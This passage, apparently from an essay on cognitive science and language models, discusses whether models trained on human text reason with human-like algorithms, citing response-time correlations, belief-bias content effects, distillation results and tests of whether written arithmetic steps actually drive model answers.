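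Response times and errors can also be evidence about an algorithm, and psychologists studying healthy people have little other evidence. But this evidence counts only where the candidate algorithms predict different results. Nearly every method of reasoning predicts more effort on harder problems, so a correlation between a model's token counts and people's response times rules out very few methods. Carrying is more informative, because it should take extra effort in column addition but not in the two-path method. Repeated attempts at one problem are also informative, because a solver that gives up and one that persists should differ in the way Wang observed.

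### What text imitation can and cannot copy

The claim that imitating human text makes networks humanlike is more plausible when networks share human habits that a task doesn't require, because similarity that the task requires can't be credited to the text. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* describes one such habit. People reason worse about logical problems that are abstract or conflict with their beliefs, and so did the language models tested. The models' confidence was also related to how long people took to answer. Logic doesn't require any of this, because an argument's validity doesn't depend on whether its conclusion is believable. The effect appeared across models with different kinds of training, and the paper describes it as fairly general among systems that learn to predict human text.

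The models' tendency to favour believable conclusions, as people do, is good evidence that they learn some human patterns of behaviour from text, but weaker evidence that they use the same algorithm. A network could favour believable conclusions simply because believable sentences are more common in text, while a person might do so because they stop checking an argument once they like its conclusion. The models also made different errors from people on the more complicated problems.

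Hu and Wang report that smaller models were trained to copy chains of reasoning written by models that had been rewarded for correct answers. The smaller models still produced extended reasoning, but the average correlation between the length of the chains and human response times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. This correlation seems to depend heavily on learning to get answers right, and less on copying the form of reasoning. The experiment doesn't rule out a role for human text, because reasoning models also begin by learning from text, and the chains that the smaller models copied came from other models.

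Text may also be limited in a more basic way. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, argue that people don't do logical reasoning in the language they speak. Arthur cites this work for its evidence from patients with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, which suggests that logic can survive without language. If that is right, what people write is a product of their reasoning, not a record of it. A learner that reproduced the text perfectly would still have to find its own way of producing it, as Claude did with 36 + 59.

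Procedures that people carry out on paper, such as column addition, are a partial exception, because text records their steps. A model that writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" can read the carry back when it reaches the tens. If its answer depends on what it has written, the model is following the human algorithm at the level of whole steps, even if it computes each step in some other way. This dependence has to be tested in each case, for example by changing the carry in a half-finished sum from 1 to 0 and checking whether the next digit drops by one. Vankov and colleagues could remove the written steps on most tasks with little loss in performance, and when Barman and colleagues asked Qwen3 32B to add five-digit numbers by a written rule, most of its correct answers came with incorrect steps. But people compare 8 with 9 in under a second without writing anything down, so a network has no record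 of the steps to copy.
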